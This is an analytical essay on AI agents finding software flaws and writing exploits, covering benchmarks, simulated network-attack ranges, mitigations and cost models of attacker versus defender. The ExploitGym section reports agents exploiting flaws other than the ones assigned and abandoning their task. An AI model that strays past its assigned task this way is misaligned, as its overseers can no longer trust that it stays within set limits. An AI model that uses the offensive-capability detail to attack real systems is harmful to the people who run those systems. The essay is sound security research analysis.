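Browsers and streaming services rely on FFmpeg, a video-processing library of about 1.5 million lines. People had fuzzed and reviewed it for two decades, Google's Big Sleep team had recently reported 13 flaws in it, and Anthropic had scanned it with Mythos. In *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, depthfirst, which sells an AI security agent, reports that its agent then found 21 more flaws using publicly available models. The work cost about $1,000 in total, which depthfirst puts at a tenth of what Anthropic had spent.

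The $1,000 total works out at $48 per flaw, but it almost certainly excludes the cost of building the agent. The result is more credible than most vendor claims because depthfirst names the affected part of FFmpeg for every flaw, had an input that reproduced each one, and reports that fixes exist. One flaw dates from 2003 and four others from 2025, so the agent found new mistakes as well as ones that earlier reviewers had overlooked.

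In two months, Unit 42's system NOVA scanned 3,915 open-source projects and produced 14,090 findings, only 85 of which matched anything in public records. NOVA read each project's history and code, built a working demonstration of each suspected flaw, and replayed it in a clean environment. Humans took part only in the final review. Memory and calculation errors, the traditional targets of fuzzing, made up 557 of the findings. Together with flaws that exhaust a machine's resources, they made up 1,121, or 8 percent. Many of the rest concerned what users are permitted to do or where a program reads and writes files.

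The small share of fuzzing-friendly flaws partly reflects which projects Unit 42 scanned. Nearly 98 percent were written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, languages that prevent most memory-safety errors, and only 39 were in C or C++. But language doesn't explain all of it, because the C and C++ projects produced 1,925 findings. Even if all 1,121 fuzzing-friendly flaws came from those projects, about 800 of their findings were of other kinds.

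The headline total needs more caution. Palo Alto Networks sells a service that blocks attacks on flaws before a patch is available, so a large number of unpatched flaws helps its business. As The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* points out, the report does not name the projects, so outsiders cannot check the findings. "Confirmed" means confirmed by Unit 42, which doesn't report how many findings the projects' maintainers accepted. Unit 42 also describes 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in a package it depends on, but these cases come from only 1,280 flaws. If the total includes those cases, it counts some flaws several times.

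### False reports and the people who check them

Most code has no exploitable flaw, so even a fairly accurate AI agent produces mostly false reports. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 functions, 20 of which are flawed. If it flags 90 percent of the flawed functions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it produces 18 true reports and about 100 false ones. If a second check rejects 95 percent of the false reports and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the true ones, about 16 true reports and 5 false ones remain.

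Models add to the problem because they tend to give the answer the question suggests. Cloudflare found that a model asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that findings hedged with words such as "potentially" far outnumbered solid ones. Cloudflare also got more false reports on code in languages that permit memory-safety errors. Its harness deliberately over-reports to miss fewer bugs, and relies on later stages to remove the false reports.

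An input that triggers a reported flaw is better evidence that the flaw is real than a language model's opinion. In DARPA's final, the organisers gave teams 13 reports from conventional analysis tools, 8 of them valid, and asked them to identify the valid ones. Two teams that relied on a language model's judgement classified 10 and 9 reports correctly, compared with the 8 they would have got right by calling every report valid. Some other teams accepted a report only if their system had found an input that triggered the flaw. Two of these teams made no mistakes, but a third matched its inputs to two invalid reports by accident. Failing to find such an input also did not prove that a report was false.

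When Palo Alto Networks scanned its own products with AI models, about 30 percent of the findings were false, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). The rate varied widely with the information engineers gave the models, and the company had spent a long time building its harness. Someone who runs a model without such a harness and sends the output straight to a project will probably do worse. *SoK* (2026), a preprint review by Lbath, Suri and colleagues at NIST and two universities, found that some published systems were as accurate as an expert, while others produced large numbers of invalid reports that maintainers had to deal with.

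A false report may cost a few cents to send, but the maintainer, often a volunteer, must read it, try to reproduce it and decide whether it is valid. Accurate reports also take time to assess. NOVA's 17 PHP projects received an average of 161 findings each. If each finding takes an hour to assess, a project's maintainer faces about four weeks of full-time work before anyone writes a fix.

Agents can also write the fix, but someone still has to check it. Zhang and colleagues gave two general-purpose patching agents the planted flaws from DARPA's final. Human reviewers examined the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, and judged 38 percent of one agent's and 46 percent of the other's to be wrong. Some suppressed the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways its tests didn't cover. Cloudflare also let Mythos Preview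 write patches, and a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

### What agents still miss

Tests on real software cannot show how many flaws an AI system misses, because nobody knows how many the software contains. Lbath and colleagues therefore rate systems by the share of their reports that are correct. Estimating how many flaws a system misses requires a test in which the flaws are already known.

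Scores on such tests vary widely with the task. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known flaws, Claude Code running the model GLM-5.3 succeeds on 84.5 percent of tasks, according to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*. For a harder test, described in *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 132 recent flaws in business logic, meaning an application's own rules about who may do what. They removed product names and other clues, then asked agents to find the flaws without being told what was wrong.

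One of these flaws was in Graylog, a program for managing log files. Ordinary users were supposed to create access tokens, which stand in for a password, only for their own accounts. The program checked whether a user was allowed to create a token but not whose account it was for, so a user could obtain one with an administrator's powers. Exploiting the flaw doesn't crash the program, which sends the same reply as it would to a legitimate request. To find the flaw, an agent has to work out the rule that the programmers meant to enforce.

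The best of six agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11 percent of its attempts. Across all six agents, about 18 percent of attempts succeeded when the agent could read the source code, compared with 11 percent when it could only use the running program. Of the 132 flaws, 69 were not found by any agent, with or without the source code.

These figures understate what a determined searcher could find, because each agent worked alone, without a harness like Cloudflare's, and had one attempt of up to 20 minutes and $5 in each setting. More time and money did not help much, however. When Yang and colleagues gave agents a larger budget on ten difficult flaws, 8 of 160 attempts succeeded. Twenty of the 160 attempts used GPT-6 Astra and all were blocked, so the study has no result for one of the strongest models available.

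NOVA's long list of access-control flaws is consistent with the low scores, because it includes only the flaws NOVA found. A system that scans thousands of projects can find many logic flaws while missing most of those present.

In DARPA's final, neither the fuzzer nor any team found seven of the planted flaws. Two of these could be triggered only by an input that passed through several steps of encryption or scrambling, and the models' small errors at each step added up. An agent might avoid this by handing such calculations to an ordinary program. Other flaws in the final made a program hang. Once a fuzzer had found one easy way to hang the program, it kept triggering that one and never reached the flaws behind it.

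### Whether training limits agents to familiar flaws

An agent that finds flaws by comparing code with past examples may be unable to find flaws that don't resemble those examples. If so, defenders could eventually find and fix most of the flaws that do, leaving little for attackers with similar models to find.

Several results suggest this. Cloudflare added its gap-filling stage because the model drifted toward types of attack that had already worked. The FFmpeg flaws were new examples of known types. Of the 21, depthfirst labeled 14 as heap buffer overflows, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, a mistake programmers have been making for decades.

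Yang and colleagues tested the role of memory by restoring the product names and other clues to 20 of their flaws. The success rate rose from 21.25 to 40.83 percent, and agents drew on specific prior knowledge of the software in about a third of the attempts with the clues visible. Some of the gain may have come from general knowledge of the software rather than memory of the flaw itself. For example, a person who knows what Graylog's user roles are for would more easily notice when one had too many permissions.

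The same experiment is also evidence against a strict limit. With the clues removed, agents still succeeded about a fifth of the time on flaws that depend on one application's own rules, which no list of past flaws contains. Big Sleep started from one change to SQLite and found a flaw in a different part of it. Outside software, Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme also went beyond what expert reviewers had found.

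Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe flaws at least ten years old in widely used code were several times more frequent in 2026 than before. The public records don't show which of these reports came from AI. If many did, models are finding mistakes that reviewers missed for a decade or more, even if the mistakes are of well-known types.

An attacker needs only a new instance of a familiar type of flaw. A heap buffer overflow, for example, can come from anything between a missing check that a student would spot and an interaction between two components that no reviewer considered together. Exhausting the familiar types would mean finding every such instance. In Unit 42's trial, different models found largely separate flaws, which suggests that no single model is close to finding them all.

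Part of the limit may come from how agents check their findings, and better training alone might not fix that. An agent can confirm a crash without being told what to look for, but it can confirm a broken rule only if it knows the rule. Yang and colleagues could score their agents because they had written down in advance what each application should forbid. If a clinic never records which staff may open which patients' files, an agent that finds a receptionist reading psychiatric notes can't tell whether this is a flaw or part of the job.

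## From a flaw to a working attack

Once an attacker finds the clinic's upload flaw, most of the work is done, because the program will save a stranger's file wherever the file name points. Most flaws are harder to exploit. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 898 real flaws in widely used software, each with an input that triggered it. With common protections switched off, the agents between them turned 239 into working exploits. Some of the other 659 may be impossible to exploit, and others were only too hard for these agents. The benchmark has no known exploit for many of its flaws, so it can't show how many are of each kind.

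### Why a crash is not yet an attack

Suppose the library that shrinks the clinic's pictures has a memory-safety error. A picture with a strange width makes the library write a few bytes past the end of a block of memory. An attacker still has to get the picture to the faulty code. If the upload page rejects strange widths before the library sees them, the flaw still exists, but an outsider can't exploit it. The tracing stage of Cloudflare's harness checks whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw.

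The attacker also has to control what the error does. A stray write often just crashes the program, which interrupts the service but reveals no patient records. To do more than crash it, the attacker must influence which bytes the library writes and what they overwrite. What they overwrite depends on what lies next to the block, which depends on what the program has done since it started.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers. In the first tier, the attacker gets the faulty code to run. In the second, the attacker supplies an input that makes the faulty version behave differently from the repaired one, for example by crashing. In the third, the attacker can read or change some memory inside one component, and in the fourth, memory anywhere in the program. In the fifth, the attacker can make the program run instructions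 of their choosing.

One flaw rarely provides all of this, so attackers often chain several. One might reveal where the program keeps its data, another might let the attacker alter that data, and a third might let the attacker escape the restricted environment the program runs in. A flaw that looks minor by itself can complete the chain. According to R&D World, Cloudflare's chief security officer reported that Mythos Preview had combined low-severity bugs into working demonstrations of an attack. So owners who rate each flaw separately and put off fixing the minor ones can misjudge their risk.

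### What mitigations do

A mitigation is a protection that leaves a flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit. The commonest ones target memory-safety errors.

With **randomised memory layout**, the operating system loads a program's parts at different positions each time the program starts. An attacker who wants to redirect the program to a particular piece of code doesn't know where that code is. With 2^28 possible positions, a blind guess has about a 1 in 270 million chance of being right, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The protection loses most of its value if another flaw reveals a single address, because the distances within each part stay the same and the attacker can calculate the other addresses in that part.

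**Control-flow checks.** Modern processors can block data from running as code, so attackers try to make a program run pieces of its own code in an order its author never intended. Control-flow checks compare each jump with a list of permitted destinations. A shadow stack keeps a protected second copy of the addresses to which functions should return, and stops the program if the two copies differ. Neither prevents an attack that changes only data, such as the field that records whether a user is an administrator.

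With **memory tagging**, the processor attaches a small label to each block of memory and to each pointer, the stored address the program uses to reach that block. If the labels don't match, the program stops. Arm's version has 16 possible labels, so a stray access to a randomly labelled block goes undetected about one time in 16. Tagging therefore protects well against an exploit that needs several wrong accesses in a row, but poorly against a single lucky attempt.

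A sandbox limits what a program can reach after an attacker takes it over. If the clinic runs its picture library in a sandbox with no access to patient files, the attacker needs a second flaw, in the sandbox itself, to read those files.

The clinic's upload flaw involves no stray memory access or unexpected jump, so only the sandbox would do much about it. Many of the access-control flaws that Unit 42 reported also involve neither, so memory protections developed over decades offer little defence against them.

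### Automatic exploits before language models

Researchers were automating exploit writing long before language models could help. In 2011 a system called AEG used symbolic execution to find flaws in 14 open-source projects and produced 16 working exploits. A year later, its successor Mayhem did the same for compiled programs without their source code. Wang and colleagues note that such systems often relied on strong assumptions, such as that the flaw was of one particular type or that certain defences were off.

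DARPA tested how far this approach could go in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In the August 2016 final, seven machines attacked one another's programs and repaired their own without human help. A later version of Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. The organisers had written the programs for the contest and ran them on an operating system with only seven basic functions, which removed most of the complexity of real software. Mayhem then entered a contest against human teams and finished last.

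### Heelan's experiment

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, which reports results obtained without such a simplified system. Heelan built agents on two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and gave them a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of web pages. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different goals and protections. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario, and Opus 4.5 solved all but two.

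Heelan allowed each attempt 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most scenarios took less than an hour. In the hardest, he combined a randomised memory layout, control-flow checks, a shadow stack and a sandbox, and removed the program's functions for using files. GPT-5.2 still wrote a file of Heelan's choosing to disk. The successful run took just over three hours and used 50 million tokens, at a cost of about $50. Including the attempts running alongside it, the total was about $150.

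The agents used known gaps in these protections, as human exploit writers usually do, and did not defeat any of them in general. However, Heelan had not seen the solution to the hardest scenario written down anywhere. QuickJS also has about a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. Heelan concluded that the number of tokens an organisation can afford, rather than the number of hackers it employs, will soon limit how many exploits it can produce. One small program is weak evidence for such a broad forecast, but larger tests followed within months.

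### Results on harder software

ExploitGym's 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent had two hours to turn each flaw into an exploit that ran unauthorized code. Wang and colleagues then turned on standard protections and repeated the tasks each agent had solved. The table shows how many tasks the three strongest models solved before and after this change.

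| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The protections stopped 71 percent of Mythos Preview's exploits, more than 80 percent of GPT-5.5's, and all 38 from the four weaker models combined. Mitigations designed against human attackers therefore still work against AI models, but they are less effective against the best ones.

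GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, successful or not, which comes to about $31,000 for the whole benchmark and about $260 per success with protections off. Agents also often ran forbidden code through a flaw other than the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times, and Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes. In a few cases the agent abandoned its assigned flaw as useless and searched for a better one.

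Lee and Brumley tested 41 known V8 flaws in the engine's normal release configuration, with its protections on. They gave the agents the official fix for each flaw, as an attacker exploiting an n-day would have. Eight publicly available models could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes, but only GPT-5.5 escaped V8's internal sandbox, and it did so on just one flaw. Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, count 21 because they include runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues work for Anthropic and ran the Claude models themselves, but Lee and Brumley checked the results.

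Mythos Preview succeeded on 44 percent of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench and, with protections on, 9 percent of those in ExploitGym. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of flaws. ExploitBench took its flaws from a list kept for exploit research, while many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws were crashes found by fuzzers, which are often hard to exploit. ExploitGym also withheld the fix from the model. A success rate for AI-written exploits therefore means little without knowing which flaws were tested and under what conditions.

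One of Mythos Preview's exploits worked almost every time, while the published exploits for the same flaw depended on chance. Reliability matters because attackers may get only one attempt at a real target. Lee had discussed the approach Mythos Preview used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

Later models do better, but their scores need to be interpreted with similar care. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's launch figures from September, reports that the model's score fell from 100 percent to 39 percent when a benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Either the model had memorized some of the old flaws or the new ones were harder.

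To avoid old flaws, the security company Irregular tests models on current software and devices with no planted flaw and no known route in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests carried out with OpenAI in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database and in a common browser's JavaScript engine, and wrote working exploits for both. But Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so a full attack on an ordinary user would need another flaw. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

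OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra, with the right tools and access, can develop new exploits across "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both statements can be true only if fully hardened targets are better defended than the "well-protected" systems, and neither company published enough detail to show how the two categories differ.

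### Attacks on whole networks

An exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine, but the valuable data is often on another. To measure how well AI models can carry out an entire attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

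AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

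A modest gain in skill is enough to double the success rate on a long attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 percent of the time would finish the attack 30 percent of the time. Raising the success rate at each step to 98.4 percent would let it finish 60 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters that these ranges had no active defenders. If a security team had a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, an attacker would get through all 32 unnoticed only about 19 percent of the time. AISI's two early ranges also lacked defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms and started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not tell from these tests how it would do against well-defended ones.

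AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route to compromise. It has three separate domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.

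Zero Energy answers part of the earlier objection. The models faced real protections and devised their own ways around them by running experiments and building tools. But nobody was monitoring or responding to alerts. AISI had also switched off one family of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

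Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI also tracks the longest tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports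 that Lyptus Research, which tested ten professionals, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

These estimates are based on few long tasks. AISI's set contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set can no longer measure how much further the strongest models could go.

### When an attack pays

Writing an exploit used to take so much skilled labour that attackers saved it for valuable targets or for software with millions of users. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that cheap agents make obscure and poorly maintained systems worth attacking too, because an attacker who tries thousands of targets can fail at nearly all of them and still profit. If an attempt costs $10 and works once in a hundred tries, the attacker profits whenever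 a success is worth more than $1,000.

Researchers can calculate this more exactly for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money automatically. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) built an agent that looks for a flaw in a contract and tests its exploit on a copy of the blockchain. It succeeded on 17 of 27 contracts in an existing test set, and each run cost between $0.01 and $3.59. Gervais and Zhou then modelled attackers and defenders who continuously scan new contracts, assuming that one in a thousand is vulnerable. Attackers broke even when an exploit was worth $6,000, but defenders only when it was worth $60,000.

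In this model, attackers and defenders pay the same to scan contracts, but attackers earn more from each flaw they find. An attacker takes all the money in the contract. A defender is an outsider who reports the flaw for a reward, typically about a tenth of the money at risk. Suppose a scan costs $6 and never misses a flaw. Finding one vulnerable contract then takes about 1,000 scans, which cost about $6,000. An attacker recovers that from a contract holding $6,000, while a defender needs one holding $60,000.

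The contract's owner is in a better position than the honest finder, because the owner breaks even at about the same value as the thief. If a contract holds $6,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being vulnerable, the owner's expected loss is up to $6, the price of one scan. The tenfold gap comes from how the industry pays people who report flaws, and owners could close it by paying larger rewards or by scanning their own contracts before publication. They have to act early because many contracts cannot be changed once they are on the blockchain.

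Newer models take more money in such tests. Cheng and colleagues gave several Claude models contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts per contract in simulation, Mythos Preview took $35 million from the 12 contracts, about $15 million more than the next best model, mostly because it was the only model to exploit every contract. With so few contracts, one or two large thefts can account for much of the apparent progress.

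### Whether more spending keeps helping

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Equal gains in the success rate therefore require exponentially more computation, as Böhme and Falk found for fuzzing. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

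An exponentially rising cost can still be affordable if it starts low enough. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If the pattern held, another 25-fold increase would bring it to 55 percent. AISI's most expensive run at 50 million tokens cost less than $60, so an attempt with 25 times the budget would cost less than $1,500. By comparison, Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for the kind of flaw in ExploitBench.

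A larger budget eventually stops helping some models. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nearly all of its exploits in the first 30 minutes of a six-hour limit. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours, with no clear levelling off. A larger budget is therefore more useful with a better model, but a poor substitute for one.

AISI also found that as the budget for each attempt grows, the cost per success first falls and later rises, because some attempts have already gone wrong and more tokens only prolong them. Once the cost per success starts to rise, an attacker does better to start a new attempt. If attempts are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 97 percent.

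Exploit writing suits this kind of repetition. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and that scores on a medical benchmark levelled off early. An attacker can also test exploits on a private copy of the target's software, where a failed attempt uses up only tokens.

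Heelan points out that the later stages of a break-in differ because the agent has to learn about the real system as it moves through a live network or quietly copies data out, and one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. He compares this to administering large online services, where one mistake can delete a production database. As of January 2026, he knew of no company that had fully automated that work. He suggests watching for one, since an agent trusted with it could probably also operate inside a victim's network.

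## Whether the supply of flaws runs out

An attacker can find only the flaws a program still has, however much they spend on searching. The number of flaws left depends on how many the program started with, how quickly people find and fix them, and how quickly programmers add more.

Suppose the clinic's supplier adds ten flaws a month to its program, while its testers find and fix 5 percent of the existing flaws each month. If the program has 1,000 flaws today, the testers remove 50 in the first month. They find fewer as the total falls, until at 200 flaws they remove ten a month, as many as the supplier adds, and the total stops falling. Either doubling the testers' speed or halving the number of new flaws would bring the total down to 100, but not to zero.

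This version treats every flaw as equally easy to find. If that is wrong, more searching by both sides has quite different effects.

### A million equally hard flaws

Ross Anderson, who had helped derive the k/t law of software testing, used an example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to show why a weak attacker can beat a rich defender. The example assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find. Suppose a large program has a million flaws, and an hour of searching has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding any particular one. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours can expect to find one flaw. A defender who searches for ten million hours can expect to find about 10,000, which is only 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's flaw.

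AI increases the amount of searching on both sides, so the table extends the example by multiplying both sides' hours by the same factor. The figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements, and they assume that the defender searches and patches first.

| Both sides' hours multiplied by | Flaws the defender has removed | Flaws the attacker expects to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
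| 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 650 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

When both sides search more, the attacker benefits at first because the defender has still missed most of the flaws. The number of flaws the attacker can expect to find peaks at a hundred times the original effort, returns to its starting level at about 650 times, and then falls sharply. At a thousand times, only about 45 flaws remain, and the attacker has about one chance in 22 of finding any of them.

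Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described the same pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They called it offensive-then-defensive scaling, meaning that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at low levels of investment and defenders benefit at high levels. They found it in models of several kinds of conflict, including ground invasions and the search for software flaws. If it holds for AI, the pessimists may be right about the next few years and the optimists about the period after that.

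In the last row, the defender must search for ten billion hours. No human workforce could do that, but Steinhardt forecasts that AI could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, or about 16 billion hours.

### Flaws of very different difficulty

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing results suggest a roughly even spread, with about as many flaws taking 100 to 1,000 hours to find as 1,000 to 10,000. Whether the supply runs out has a very different answer under this spread than if all flaws were equally hard to find.

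Let r be the chance of finding a particular flaw in one hour, and let the density of flaws at each r be c/r. The constant c sets how many flaws there are, and each tenfold range of difficulty contains about 2.3c of them. A flaw survives D hours of the defender's searching with probability e^(−rD). An attacker who then searches for A hours finds it with probability 1 − e^(−rA). Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of r gives the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find:

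c × ln(1 + A/D)

The hours each side spends searching affect the result only through their ratio, so if both search a thousand times as much, the attacker expects to find exactly as many flaws as before. The defender has removed the flaws the attacker could once find, but the attacker can now find harder ones.

If c is 10, for example, each tenfold range contains about 23 flaws. An attacker who searches as long as the defender expects to find about seven flaws. An attacker with a tenth of the defender's hours expects to find about one, and an attacker with a hundredth expects 0.1. The lone attacker in Anderson's example, who has one ten-thousandth of the defender's hours, expects 0.001.

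So a defender facing a weak attacker does much better under the even spread, but can never finish finding flaws while it continues. The spread must end in a finite program, because some flaw is the hardest to find. Once defenders can find even the hardest flaws, the attacker's prospects collapse, as in the last rows of the table. Nobody knows how far away that point is for any large program.

### Security as a spending contest

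In April, Breunig (2026) reached a similar conclusion from AISI's tests in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. AISI had allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, which cost about $12,500 per attempt with Mythos Preview. It found that models were still making progress as their budgets grew. Breunig argued that if this continues, defenders must use more tokens to look for exploits than attackers do. Cheaper tokens would not help defenders, because attackers can buy them too. The title refers to proof of work, the system that secures some cryptocurrencies, in which success depends on the amount of computation rather than on ingenuity.

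This matches the formula's main result, but the formula has no threshold at which the defender wins. With c at 10, a defender who spends slightly more than the attacker still leaves about seven flaws for the attacker to find. Breunig expects the value of an exploit to limit what attackers will pay. If an exploit is worth $100,000 and the attacker spends all of it, the defender needs to spend about $10 million to reduce the number of flaws the attacker is expected to find to 0.1. A browser maker may be able to afford that, but the clinic's supplier cannot.

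The evidence for Breunig's premise is also weaker than it looks. AISI measured how far models got through a weakly defended network, not whether they would keep finding new flaws in one well-defended program. AISI had found diminishing returns in its separate work on token budgets.

The attackers' results have kept improving. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a guide on a personal website, reports that by July four publicly released models with private weights had finished the same range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, had finished it in 1 of 10. No AI company can monitor for misuse when an attacker runs such a model on private computers.

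Some programmers, worried about attacks through the libraries they depend on, have suggested having an AI rewrite the few functions they need. Breunig advises against this, because the companies that use an open-source library can together spend far more on securing it than any one of them could spend on a private replacement. He admits that a flaw in a popular library is also worth more to an attacker. If a thousand companies each contribute $1,000, the defence has a thousand times the budget of one company, but the ratio of defensive to offensive spending stays the same if attackers also spend a thousand times as much.

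In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), Schneier sees more benefit in private code. Outsiders usually can't get a copy of a program that an AI wrote for one organisation, so they can't search it for flaws at leisure. An exploit for it also works against only one target. Schneier agrees with Breunig that defenders gain by sharing what they find. He adds that attackers already get more from their work in a similar way, by using one discovery against many targets.

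Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, quotes Breunig's rule and rejects it. He argues that AI's ability to find flaws is a severe but temporary problem, and that defenders will end up better off than before, because better programming languages, testing and program design have been reducing the number of flaws for decades. In the formula, these improvements lower c, which defenders can do without outspending attackers. Cutting c to a tenth reduces the attacker's expected haul tenfold at any level of spending. Buterin has a stake in the answer, since Ethereum's smart contracts hold money that nobody can recover after a theft, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives.

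### What older records show

Long before AI could search code, researchers studied whether the supply of flaws was running out. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla examined how often people reported flaws in several operating systems after each release. If searching were depleting the supply, reports should have become rarer, but Rescorla found no clear decline. He concluded that finding and publishing flaws might do little to make software safer, since each announcement helps attackers and hardly reduces the number of flaws left.

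Two years later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*, a study of the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers place unusual emphasis on security. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and worked out when each reported flaw had entered the code, so they could count old flaws separately from newly added ones. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start became significantly rarer.

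But the decline was slow. The median lifetime of those original flaws was at least 2.6 years. If the stock halves every 2.6 years, cutting it to a tenth takes almost nine years. About 62 percent of the flaws reported during the study were already in the code when it began.

Both studies depend on what human searchers reported. A fall in reports can mean that few flaws remain, or that the remaining ones are too hard for those people to find. OpenBSD's record doesn't show which is true, and a better search method would find many more flaws only in the second case.

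### When two searchers find the same flaw

Researchers can also estimate how many flaws a program has from the overlap between independent searches, the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose two people search the same program independently. One finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The second person found 20 percent of the first person's flaws. If the second person's 80 flaws are also 20 percent of the total, the program has about 400.

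This estimate tends to be too low. Both searchers find the easy flaws, so their lists overlap more than they would if every flaw were equally hard to find, and the estimate misses the hard flaws that neither was likely to find.

Before AI, independent searchers found fairly few of the same flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied about 200 secret zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws and found that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The higher figure comes largely from flaws in browsers and phones, which many people search at once. The lower figure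 is for secret exploits, which are more likely to use flaws that are hard to find.

If attackers and defenders find mostly different flaws, an attacker who keeps a flaw secret can expect it to last, and defenders who fix thousands of flaws may fix few of the ones the attacker holds.

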